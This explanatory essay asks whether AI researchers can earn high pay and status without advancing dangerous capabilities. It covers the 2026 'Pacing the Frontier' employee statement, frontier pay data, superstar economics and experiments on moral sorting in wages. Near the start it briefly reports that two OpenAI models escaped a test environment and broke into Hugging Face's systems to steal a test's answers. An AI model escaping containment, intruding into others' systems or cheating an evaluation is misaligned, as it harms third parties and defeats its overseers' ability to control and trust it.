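# Can AI researchers have high pay and promotion without advancing dangerous capabilities?

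## What the question asks

Some of the best-paid and most admired jobs in AI consist of making the most advanced systems more capable. Many researchers, including many who hold those jobs, think this work raises the risk of a catastrophe. A researcher who wants to stop adding to dangerous capabilities may have to give up money, promotion, reputation and access to computers. How much they give up depends on how employers, funders and governments hand out those rewards.

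The conflict became public on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that development might then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build such tools. Stan (2026) noted that day, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, that they do not ask anyone to slow down now. The statement came when it did partly because two OpenAI models had recently escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were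 taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the incident alarmed people both inside and outside the companies.

Along with safety specialists, the signers included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, and it includes several people who work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. One OpenAI signer, Geoff Penington, said he used to wish big training wins were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Zvi Mowshowitz collected that comment and many like it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

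Mowshowitz relays a count, based on LinkedIn's staff figures, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. The staff figures cover whole companies, so these percentages are a poor guide to opinion among researchers, and Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. Signing also required little sacrifice, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and it commits nobody to giving up money. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Their reasons aren't listed, but some may have feared for their careers and others may dislike publicity.

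The signers say they are carrying on because of competition. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An individual researcher is in a similar position. An engineer who stops loses the salary, and the company looks for a replacement. But an employer or a funder can change the researcher's payoffs without a treaty, by changing what it rewards.

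By 2023, people who worry about AI were putting the problem this way in online forum debates about why a researcher would choose safety over capabilities. One rough calculation from that time assumed that a researcher sees a 5% chance that their safety work will cut the probability of human extinction by five percentage points. It also assumed that they value their own life at $6.5 million, which is within the range economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. The work is then worth 0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million, or $16,250, to the researcher personally. Spending five years on a graduate stipend of $35,000 a year instead of a software salary of $123,000 would cost them $440,000. If the calculation includes all eight billion lives, at $20 million each, the same work is worth $400 trillion.

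The inputs are guesses, and a 5% chance of changing humanity's fate that much is far too high for one person. But even at 5%, the benefit to the researcher is worth much less than the income they give up, because almost all of it goes to other people.

### The terms

Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research is work meant to reduce or measure the risk that AI systems cause harm. A single project can be both, because capability research is defined by its effect and safety research by its purpose. Some safety work does advance capabilities. A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable AI models. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control.

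Some kinds of capability work do much more than others to bring very powerful AI closer. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide that the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in 2023 and revised in August 2024, tries to rank them. According to the guide, training larger models on more data with more computing power probably contributes most. Better model designs, algorithms and data may also matter a lot. Fine-tuning a finished model or building applications on it matters less, although good products attract investment that pays for further development. This ranking is probably out of date. If companies are close to automating AI research, someone who turns a trained model into a good research assistant is also helping to build its successor.

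### Three rewards and four ways to separate them

"Reward" covers at least pay, status and resources. Pay includes salary, bonuses and company shares. Status includes job titles, promotion and the respect of other researchers. The most important resource is computing power, which much modern AI research requires. Researchers can have one of these without the others. For example, a company could pay its safety staff the same as everyone else but still make them wait for computing power.

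Decoupling means breaking the link between a researcher's rewards and their contribution to dangerous capabilities. People use the idea in four senses:

- The researcher does a different task for the same employer, for example by moving from pretraining to a safety team at the same grade.
- The researcher takes an equally good job with another employer, such as a university, a nonprofit or a government institute.
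- The researcher's pay does not depend on the company's success, so that a setback for the company costs them nothing.
- The researcher can refuse a project, or leave altogether, without losing money or standing.

A person can have one of these without the others. A safety researcher who holds a lot of company shares doesn't work on advancing capabilities, but still grows richer when the company's capabilities advance. A capability researcher on a plain cash salary spends every day advancing dangerous capabilities, even though their pay doesn't depend on the share price. Freedom to refuse matters most where the employer would struggle to replace the person, and frontier staff have what 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* calls "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon".

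### A simple formula

It helps to write the reward for a job as a sum:

reward = base + k × capability contribution + m × safety contribution + g × skill

The base is what anyone in the job gets. Each unit of contribution brings an extra reward, k for capabilities and m for safety, and g is the return to skill, whatever the researcher uses it for. The formula is meant to separate two goals that are easy to confuse. No company publishes such a formula, and nobody can measure "units" of contribution precisely.

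Strong decoupling means that a researcher gains nothing by adding to capabilities (k = 0). Weak decoupling means that a job that contributes almost nothing to capabilities pays as much as other jobs for the same skill.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that base pay is $200,000 and a researcher's skill adds $300,000. Over a year the researcher makes ten units of capability contribution, and k is $50,000 per unit, which adds $500,000 and brings the total to $1 million. An equally skilled colleague who works only on safety, in a company where m is zero, gets $500,000. The researcher would therefore lose $500,000 a year by moving to the colleague's job.

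A company could close the pay gap by setting k to zero. Both researchers would earn $500,000, or $1 million each if the company raised the base to $700,000 to keep its staff. Either way, an eleventh unit of capability would not raise anyone's pay. The company could also leave k unchanged and reward safety work enough to make up the $500,000 difference, or an outside employer could offer the higher base. The capability researcher would still gain $50,000 from every further unit, but anyone who wanted to stop advancing capabilities could do so without losing pay.

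Weak decoupling looks much easier to achieve. It takes one willing employer with enough money, whereas strong decoupling requires a frontier company to stop rewarding work on the capabilities it sells. But weak decoupling also achieves less, because it draws away only researchers who already want to leave. Researchers who aren't worried about AI still have the same reason to advance capabilities, and the company can hire more of them with the salaries it saves or money from its next investment round.

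Two complications affect both versions. First, employers cannot see skill directly. If they judge it by a person's past capability results, pay still depends on those results through g, even when k is zero on paper. Second, employees may hold shares in the company. One engineer's work rarely changes the value of a whole company, so k for that engineer may be tiny, but every employee with shares, including recruiters and safety researchers, gains when the company advances. In the formula, the base rises with everybody's capability work, so independence from the company's success needs a separate place among the four senses.

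The same calculation applies to status and computing power, each with its own k. A safety job might match a capability job on salary but offer far less status and computing power.

### Whether frontier work raises the risk

All of this assumes that capability research at the frontier is dangerous, and informed people disagree about that.

The simplest case for the assumption is that work that brings powerful AI sooner leaves everyone less time to prepare. Frontier companies are competing to build highly powerful, general AI, and nobody yet knows how to make it safe. 80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful" and thinks it applies to the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including marketing and fundraising. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety, argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of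 catastrophe should consider speeding up public progress "obviously bad", and that exceptions need far better evidence than people usually offer. Some critics go further and hold that even safety teams do harm, because their work makes models easier to sell and gives the company an excuse to carry on. If they are right, moving to a safety team at the same employer does not count as decoupling.

Others think that a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer. It can study the most advanced models directly, warn others when it finds a danger, and set standards that rivals copy. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a policy Anthropic published in 2023, which tied its development of more powerful models to safety measures; OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year. Another argument is that delay can backfire, because if computing power keeps accumulating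 while research stands still, progress may come later in a more sudden burst, with less time to adapt. On this view, some capability work is worth rewarding if a careful company does it.

Much depends on whether any company is careful enough, and colleagues who agree about the danger still disagree about what to do. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned in September 2026 over the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan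 yet. Hubinger had signed the same statement and still worked at Anthropic at the time of the reply.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that capability deserves such a central place. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its chief executives' belief that a sufficiently powerful AI would overcome every obstacle. Critics who believe this naturally make slowing capabilities their main defence. Kapoor and colleagues would rather spread effort across many defences, and they consider resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks, the most neglected. They grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, and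 they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This is evidence against the most urgent forecasts, but only for the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, moving a researcher from capabilities to AI safety helps less than the other two camps think, and some of the money would do more good paying people to strengthen the institutions that have to cope with AI.

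Another doubt is about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work if a given person did not. Frontier companies attract plenty of applicants, so perhaps one refusal changes nothing. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and because high salaries and rapid hiring suggest that talent is scarce. That seems right, but it shows only that a departure hurts the company, not how much. The harm surely differs between losing a chief scientist and losing a new graduate.

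People on different sides of these disputes can all want pay to depend less on advancing capabilities. Someone who trusts a frontier company to be careful is relying on its staff to notice if it stops. 80,000 Hours warns that the financial and social incentives of these jobs might make it harder to think objectively about risks. The employees best placed to notice a problem also often have the most to lose by acting on it.

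## Why work at the frontier pays so much

How much a frontier researcher has to lose depends on why companies pay so much. Companies with enormous budgets would pay very unequal salaries even if the best researchers were only slightly better than everyone else, though some may be vastly better.

### A small gain on a large budget

If a company plans to spend $10 billion on computing power for training in a year, a researcher who finds a way to get the same results with 1% less computing saves it $100 million. The company would probably spend that money on a better model rather than keep it, but the researcher's work is capability research in both cases.

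The researcher won't get $100 million, because somebody else could have done most of the same work. Say the next-best candidate would have found a saving of 0.9%, worth $90 million, and enough people are at that level that the company can hire one for $2 million. The better researcher is then worth $10 million more to the company. If a rival with the same budget wants the same person, the two companies can bid the pay up to about $12 million, so someone who is 11% better at the job earns six times as much. A rival with a budget of only $2 billion would drop out at about $4 million, and the first company would need to offer only slightly more. The difference between the two candidates is worth $1,000 a year to a university group with $1 million of computing power.

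These numbers are invented, and companies can't know in advance who will find what, which lowers their bids. But real budgets are about this large. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against $3.152 billion on staff, according to its stock-market listing prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Some of that computing power serves customers instead of training models, but a 1% saving is worth just as much there. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

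The extra reward for each unit of capability contribution (k in the previous section's formula) therefore grows with the computing budget. Most safety work has no such multiplier. If a researcher shows that a model is dangerous, most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, while the company may face a delay.

A limit on training compute would therefore lower the pay premium without anyone regulating pay, and so would a fall in investment. 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that these salaries will last only as long as employers have the cash to pay them. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and Amazon's part of that spending is about to exceed the cash its business generates.

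### Superstars, rivals and secrets

Slightly better workers can earn much more than their peers, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a large market and hiring more people of slightly lower ability can't make up for the difference in quality. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares the spread of pay within US occupations. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns only 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

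AI research meets both conditions. A handful of models serve hundreds of millions of users, so an improvement reaches all of them at once. Companies have computing power for only so many experiments, which makes it hard to replace good judgement about experiments with a larger number of researchers. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they learn from the same two.

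Nobody has tested this explanation properly because there is no good measure of a researcher's quality. Epoch AI concedes that companies may overestimate how much quality matters, and that many top researchers also manage teams, which would raise their pay anyway.

If the superstar effect explains most of the gap, 80,000 Hours overestimates how strongly high salaries show that one researcher's refusal matters. In the example above, the company that pays six times as much gets only about a tenth more progress. If the $12 million researcher quits the field, the next-best person would contribute about nine-tenths as much. A refusal by everyone at that level would reduce the company's progress far more.

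Rivalry can push pay higher still. Suppose that losing the better researcher to the rival also costs the first company $10 million in business. It will then pay up to $20 million extra, $10 million for the saving and $10 million to keep the researcher from the rival, and so will the rival. If bidding reaches that limit, the winner pays $20 million for a $10 million saving, and the loser is $10 million poorer. Both would have been better off if neither had hired the researcher.

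Ning thinks employers set top AI salaries mainly by asking what they would lose if a competitor had the person. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders spending huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. The stakes are much larger in frontier AI, where a company that automated a large part of human labour might earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

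Companies also pay for what a recruit already knows. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes this as buying "recipes": how large to make a model, how to mix the data, which training route to take, and which tricks matter. Some candidates give away their team's methods even in job interviews. Somebody who watched an expensive experiment fail at one company can save the next company from repeating it. One headhunter quoted in the article estimates that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run. Zhou Chang, who had led pretraining at Alibaba for models that handle images as well as text, moved to ByteDance in 2024, and ByteDance soon made a breakthrough in the same area.

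So bidding for researchers spreads capabilities from company to company. It also ties pay to past capability research in a way that is hard to undo. Knowledge of a new training method is worth a lot of money to a rival company but very little to a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and it loses its value once everyone has it. A researcher who is thinking of leaving capability work therefore has a financial reason to take one more job in it first.

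### Two decades of US earnings

The best data on researchers' pay end in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links researchers' publications to US Census Bureau data on their employers and earnings. It follows 42,000 people who published mainly on AI and related topics from 2001 to 2021. The paper counts anyone whose main job is at a university or college as an academic and everyone else as working in industry. It gives earnings in 2015 dollars.

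In 2001, an AI researcher at the threshold of the top 1% earned $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in academia, a gap of $294,000. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, and the gap had grown fivefold to about $1.5 million. Among scientists in general, the same gap grew by only 75%. Top pay in industry began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, around the time AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and large technology companies began investing heavily. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

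The $1.5 million gap is between different people, so it doesn't measure how much a researcher would gain by moving. Akcigit and colleagues made a better comparison for that purpose. They compared researchers who left academia for industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one university to another in the same year. Including only people who changed jobs removes some of the difference between those who tend to move and those who tend to stay, though people with unusually good offers are still more likely to accept them.

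Three years after moving to industry, researchers earned 63% more than if their pay had followed that of the university movers. They published about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. The increase in patents was from a low base. The chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by six percentage points, while the chance of publishing any paper fell by thirty.

For a typical researcher, the financial reward for leaving academia was large but far less than fivefold, and an ambitious funder could match it. This isn't true of the top 1%. Leaving also makes it harder to return, because someone who stops publishing has less to show a university later. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

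None of this isolates the premium for capability research, because "industry" in the study includes hospitals and banks as well as AI companies, and Akcigit and colleagues don't separate capability researchers from safety researchers. Their earnings data include shares and options once these count as wages but omit unexercised options and capital gains, so they probably understate pay at the top.

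### Offers and payments since 2025

In 2025 Meta set out to build a "superintelligence" laboratory and hired eight researchers from OpenAI within two weeks. 钟 (2026) recounts in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared this to a break-in. Press reports put Meta's signing bonuses at up to $100 million. 宁 collects the reactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, both confirmed that Meta was making offers. Mann added that such sums were cheap compared with the value a researcher creates for the company. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, denied that anyone had received a signing bonus that large and said the figure lumped together different kinds of pay.

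Later reports gave higher figures. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions an offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years, and 钟 relays reports of up to $300 million over the same period. 钟 adds that some of these numbers are inflated.

All of these are offers, and the employee may receive far less. Large packages usually consist mostly of shares that the employee gains over several years. In September 2026, a researcher left Meta one year after joining with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The terms aren't public, but if the package was spread evenly over four years, the researcher would have kept about a quarter of it. Despite such offers, Meta lost 785 research scientists in a year and hired 778, according to a count cited by 宁.

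Figures for actual spending are rarer, and the best come from Anthropic. It spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, which Kabir calculates as $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that $1.1 billion of this was the cost of share awards. The remaining $600 million, about $450,000 a year per person, paid for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

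These averages cover all 5,300 employees, including people in sales and finance, so they don't show what a pretraining researcher earns or whether a safety researcher earns less. Shares make up nearly two-thirds of the average employee's pay, but the share figure is an accounting cost, and what employees eventually receive depends on the price at which they can sell. Still, the averages show that very high pay at Anthropic extends well beyond a few stars.

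The evidence for other companies is weaker. 钟 gives an average of about $1.5 million in share pay at OpenAI, and between $500,000 and $2 million a year for most senior researchers at Google DeepMind, without saying how these numbers were obtained. In China, where ByteDance and Tencent lead their own bidding war, 华尔街见闻 reports that 10 to 20 people at each large company have packages above 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million). Ordinary researchers there now regard 2 million yuan as the minimum, compared with 1 million yuan the year before.

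### Could employers stop offering it?

Sanders and Schneier want scientific institutions to stop competing on these terms. They worry more about the future of science than about catastrophic risk. They argue that high salaries draw young researchers away from universities, which do curiosity-driven work and provide independent criticism, and that such salaries rest on the myth of the engineer who achieves ten times as much as anyone else. They cite research showing that papers by larger teams have more impact, and conclude that money achieves more when spent on building strong institutions than on recruiting individuals.

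They advise universities and "mission-driven labs" to raise the pay of graduate students and postdocs and limit pay growth for star professors. They also recommend rewarding public service in promotion, defending researchers' intellectual freedom, and building AI as a public good, as two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre did with Apertus, an open language model. *How sky-high AI pay warps science*, a short summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes the proposal as covering technology companies too.

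If one frontier company stopped bidding for researchers while its rivals continued, it would save some money on pay but lose some progress, and its rivals would hire the people it had turned down. The two bidders in the example are in a prisoner's dilemma. They can't easily agree to stop, because US antitrust law forbids employers to hold down pay by agreement. Only a government could impose a limit, and it would have to cover shares as well as salaries.

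Such a limit would probably do little to slow capability research directly. The researchers would have few better-paid places to go, and the companies could spend the savings on chips. It would instead help with weak decoupling, because a university or nonprofit could match frontier pay for much less money.

Universities can follow the advice without anyone's agreement, since they were outbid for the top 1% long before 2025. They can offer freedom instead, and Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that researchers in industry accept about 20% less pay for jobs that let them publish. If moving to industry brings a 63% raise, the academic job pays about 39% less, so the freedom to publish might make up for about half of the difference. But at the threshold of the top 1%, academics earned 80% less in 2021, so a 20% discount would make little difference.

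The argument from teamwork is weaker against the companies. The superstar effect requires only a small advantage that a team can't reproduce by adding members, and a large team may owe much of its success to the person who chooses its experiments. Sanders and Schneier have a point if companies are buying talent for show, and the departures from Meta suggest that some of the money was wasted. But companies that conclude they are wasting money can cut their offers without being asked.

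Competing on mission does seem to work for one frontier company, Anthropic. 钟 cites an estimate that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic warns investors that staff who joined for its safety mission may leave if they feel it isn't living up to its values. But Anthropic also pays very well, and its shares were rising fast, so it is hard to tell how much of the attraction is the mission.

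### If AI does the research

Companies are trying to automate much of this work, and the effect on pay depends on which parts they automate. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments while people still decide which experiments to run, the best decision-makers become more valuable because each directs far more work. Epoch AI expects this, and suggests that $100 million a year might not be enough to hire the very best. Junior engineers would fare worse, since the agents compete with them directly. Sanders and Schneier believe technology companies are already betting on replacing many entry-level and mid-level engineers.

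If AI also learns to choose experiments well, the pay premium for this skill should fall sharply. A company whose agents learn something from three experiments out of ten has no reason to pay extra for a human who does the same. It can also run as many copies of the agents as its computing power allows, which gives it many well-chosen experiments at low cost.

Anthropic's accounts show no sign of a collapse so far. According to 杨, its staff costs fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but only because revenue grew faster than pay. The company also says it now spends more on its own use of AI than on its employees, though *KI vor Menschen?* (2026), a German news report, points out that it used an accounting trick to get this result.

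Researchers' pay seems most likely to rise and then fall steeply, but no one knows when. Researchers who expect the fall within a few years have a reason to earn as much as they can before then. For many of them, the best-paid work available will be automating AI research, which makes the fall come sooner.

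## How pay selects the people who do the work

Employers have to pay extra to fill jobs that people dislike, and economists call the extra pay a compensating differential. The usual examples are dangerous or dirty jobs, but in 1776 Adam Smith applied the idea to jobs that people considered disgraceful. He thought opera singers earned so much partly because the public looked down on performing for money. If many researchers think it is wrong to make AI more capable, companies may have to pay them extra to do it, and the people who mind least will take most of the jobs.

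### When a worker takes the job

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turn this idea into a rule. A worker takes a job if

wage − effort − (moral aversion × perceived immorality) ≥ value of the best alternative

A job's perceived immorality is the same for everyone, while moral aversion differs from person to person. Moral aversion is a dislike of doing the work personally, perhaps because other people will know about it. It doesn't depend on how much harm the worker actually adds.

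Suppose three equally skilled researchers each have an alternative worth $150,000 a year, and the effort of a research job costs them the equivalent of $50,000. A job that nobody objects to has to pay $200,000. Another job scores 10 for perceived immorality, and for each point the researchers want an extra $0, $5,000 and $20,000 respectively. They will ask for $200,000, $250,000 and $400,000.

A company that needs only one of the three researchers can hire the one with no scruples for $200,000, with no premium. If it needs all three and pays them equally, it has to offer each of them $400,000, so the researcher with no scruples gets an extra $200,000 because the most reluctant one won't work for less. The premium therefore depends on the most reluctant person the company needs to hire. It also depends on the company's reputation. If the company persuades everyone that the job scores only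 2, the most reluctant researcher will take it for $240,000.

By this rule, the cost of weak decoupling varies by researcher. The most reluctant researcher values the $400,000 job no more than a $200,000 job with a clear conscience, so an employer can draw that person into safety research for much less than a frontier company pays. The employer has to match the full $400,000 to draw in the researcher with no scruples.

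### Swiss wages and two laboratory markets

Schneider and colleagues first looked for the premium in real wages. They asked 177 Swiss students to rate 20 industries from very moral to very immoral, and compared the ratings with hourly wages from a government survey covering 2010 to 2016. After they adjusted for age, experience, management duties and several other differences, an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8% more. Because the researchers had chosen these industries themselves, they repeated the comparison with 50 industries picked by assistants who did not know the research question. The premium was then 7.4% with students' ratings and 9.1% with ratings from a broader sample of the Swiss population.

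These figures can't show that immorality causes the higher pay. Lending, for example, scored badly, but banks may pay well for many other reasons. Schneider and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which only the morality of the job differed.

In the first, 240 participants in Zurich competed in groups of six for work as advisers. An adviser recommended one of ten options to a client who did not know their effects. Nine of the options each earned the client one franc and paid for a child's malaria treatment. The tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. In some markets the job was to recommend a good option, and in others it was to recommend the bad one and tell the client that it would save the most children.

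Beforehand, everyone had played a game in which they could lie for money at the expense of another person and the malaria fund. Schneider and colleagues classed the 66 people who lied for gain as less concerned with morality and the other 174 as more concerned. When the job was honest, almost everyone wanted it and both groups asked for the same pay. When it was dishonest, the more concerned group offered to work only 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the less concerned group. More than a fifth of the more concerned group never offered at any wage, even though they could see others earning money every round. The honest job paid about 3 francs per round, and the dishonest job paid 1.5 to 3 francs more, a gap that grew over time.

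The three economists ran this experiment in early 2017 but registered it only in May 2020 (registry entry by Brun, Schneider and Weber, 2020, also titled *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*). Registering an experiment after running it does not stop researchers from choosing the analysis that looks best. The economists registered the second experiment in advance, and it found the same two effects.

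The second experiment also tested why scrupulous people stay away. Refusing a job in the first experiment could prevent harm, because a firm might be left without an adviser. In the second, 354 participants competed for a fixed number of jobs, and a computer filled any job that no human would take. The job was to give Americans false information about gun deaths among children and to move money from Everytown, a gun-safety charity, to the National Rifle Association. For each job, a worker could give up 0.20 francs to move 0.40 francs instead of 0.60, which the computer never did. Anyone who cared only about results therefore had a reason to take the job and do less damage than the computer would.

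Scrupulous participants were still more reluctant to take the job. They applied 79% of the time, compared with 97% for less scrupulous participants, and asked for an average of 1.98 francs, compared with 1.13. They got a job in 44% of rounds, compared with 65% for the others. One participant left the experiment and gave up the earnings, despite knowing that the final donations would be the same. The job paid about half a franc more than a neutral one. Most scrupulous participants did apply most of the time, so their aversion made them less common in the job but did not keep them out of it.

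Some markets offered a moral version of the job, in which workers sent true information and moved money to the gun-safety charity. It paid the same as neutral work, so although people wanted extra money to do something wrong, they didn't accept less to do something good. This suggests that employers can't count on the benefits of safety research to attract staff at lower pay.

Workers in the moral job could also give up 0.20 francs, to move more money to the charity. They did so only 17% of the time, while workers in the immoral job paid to reduce the harm 34% of the time. Schneider and colleagues had expected the opposite, since the immoral job attracted less scrupulous people. Workers in the immoral job may have wanted to make up for taking it, and those in the moral job may have felt that they had already done enough. The immoral job's higher pay probably mattered too, since the difference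 shrinks to ten percentage points and could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for wages.

Character still affected how people behaved within these jobs. Across both kinds of work, scrupulous workers made the costly choice 40% of the time and the others 16%. An employer who filled an immoral job with more scrupulous people would probably have got even better behaviour.

A few days before the first experiment, and before anyone had mentioned morality to them, participants rated how willing they would be to work in the 20 industries and for 26 well-known firms. Those who later lied for gain were more willing than the others to work in industries and for firms with a bad reputation. These are only stated preferences, but they suggest that the sorting also happens outside the laboratory.

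### What carries over to AI

Everyone in the first experiment could see that the bad advice took medicine away from children. Many frontier researchers, by contrast, think their work does good. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, or who believes that a careful company should lead the field, sees the work as morally neutral or even good. A company that can fill its posts with such people doesn't have to pay a moral premium. Competition for scarce skill can explain frontier pay without one, so a million-dollar package doesn't by itself show that a researcher thinks the work is wrong.

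Sorting probably happens in AI too, but it may depend on researchers' beliefs about the danger as much as on their scruples. Suppose two researchers have the same moral aversion of $20,000 per point. One thinks catastrophe is very unlikely and scores the job at 1, while the other thinks it quite likely and scores it at 10. The first needs $20,000 in compensation and the second $200,000, although they are equally conscientious. A company that offers everyone the same pay will end up with more of the optimists. Its staff may then sincerely report that the danger is small, partly because people who thought otherwise never joined. The sorting is far from complete, since hundreds of frontier employees signed the July 2026 statement.

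Many worried researchers justify taking a frontier job by arguing that someone else would do the work with less care. The job in the second experiment was set up to make that argument correct, and some scrupulous people still didn't take it. Companies can't count on conscientious people to apply just because they would do some good inside. But the people who did take the job behaved better than expected, so it would be wrong to assume that those who join a frontier company don't care.

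Campaigners who want to slow AI down could try to make capability research disreputable. Under the acceptance rule, this would raise the companies' wage bill and drive away some staff. The companies could easily afford the higher wages. If Anthropic had paid its staff 10% more in the first half of 2026, its combined spending on staff and computing would have risen by less than 3%. Losing staff would matter more, but the first to leave would be those most likely to object when something goes wrong.

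Some researchers have strong moral objections to particular kinds of AI work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people in autumn 2019 who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% felt that way about military logistics. If their own employer decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

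In the same survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. That is a much weaker view than thinking capability research is wrong, and researchers can easily hold it while doing capability research. The survey is seven years old, only 17% of those invited took part, and threatening to resign is easier in a questionnaire than at work. Still, the results suggest that researchers object more readily to working on a weapon than to a training run that makes a model better at everything.

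### Whether high salaries would attract the wrong people to safety

If high pay draws unscrupulous people into bad work, it might also attract people to good work who don't care about its purpose. People concerned about AI safety have debated in online forums whether to offer salaries of $250,000 or more, then typical for a capability researcher who might be persuaded to switch to safety work.

The critics objected to giving influence over research directions to anyone who would not take a safety research job for less than $250,000. They were happy for a researcher in the San Francisco area to earn $100,000 or $125,000, and did not mind if someone who would have come for that amount received more. Nobody can easily tell whether safety research has made the world safer, so a person who mainly wants money can do well by producing work that looks important, and low pay would at least reveal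 who cares. The critics accepted curiosity as a motive, and they were less sure that the argument applied to engineers, who mostly carry out other people's plans.

Supporters of higher pay answered that San Francisco is full of ambitious people who work 70 hours a week on AI, and that it would be better if some of them competed to solve safety problems. They argued that motives hardly matter if someone makes a large and demonstrable advance, and that senior researchers could act as gatekeepers and call out empty work. One supporter thought it would be worth paying $250,000 just to keep a person out of the race to build very powerful AI. A critic replied that this works only if few others are ready to take that person's place.

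Economists have tested a similar worry about public servants. In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports that the government advertised a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos in 65 randomly chosen places and 3,750 pesos in 41 others. Applicants in the places offered the higher salary had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored half a point higher on a 12-question reasoning test. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service. The higher salary raised the share of selected candidates who took the job from 43% to 58%, mainly because recruiters could reach more of them when they called back.

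The evidence on what applicants had done for others is mixed. Where the pay was higher, the share of applicants who had done charity work in the past year was about ten percentage points lower, but the share who had volunteered was about the same. Higher pay clearly attracted more able people and did not obviously attract more selfish ones. Dal Bó and colleagues didn't measure how well the agents did their jobs afterwards.

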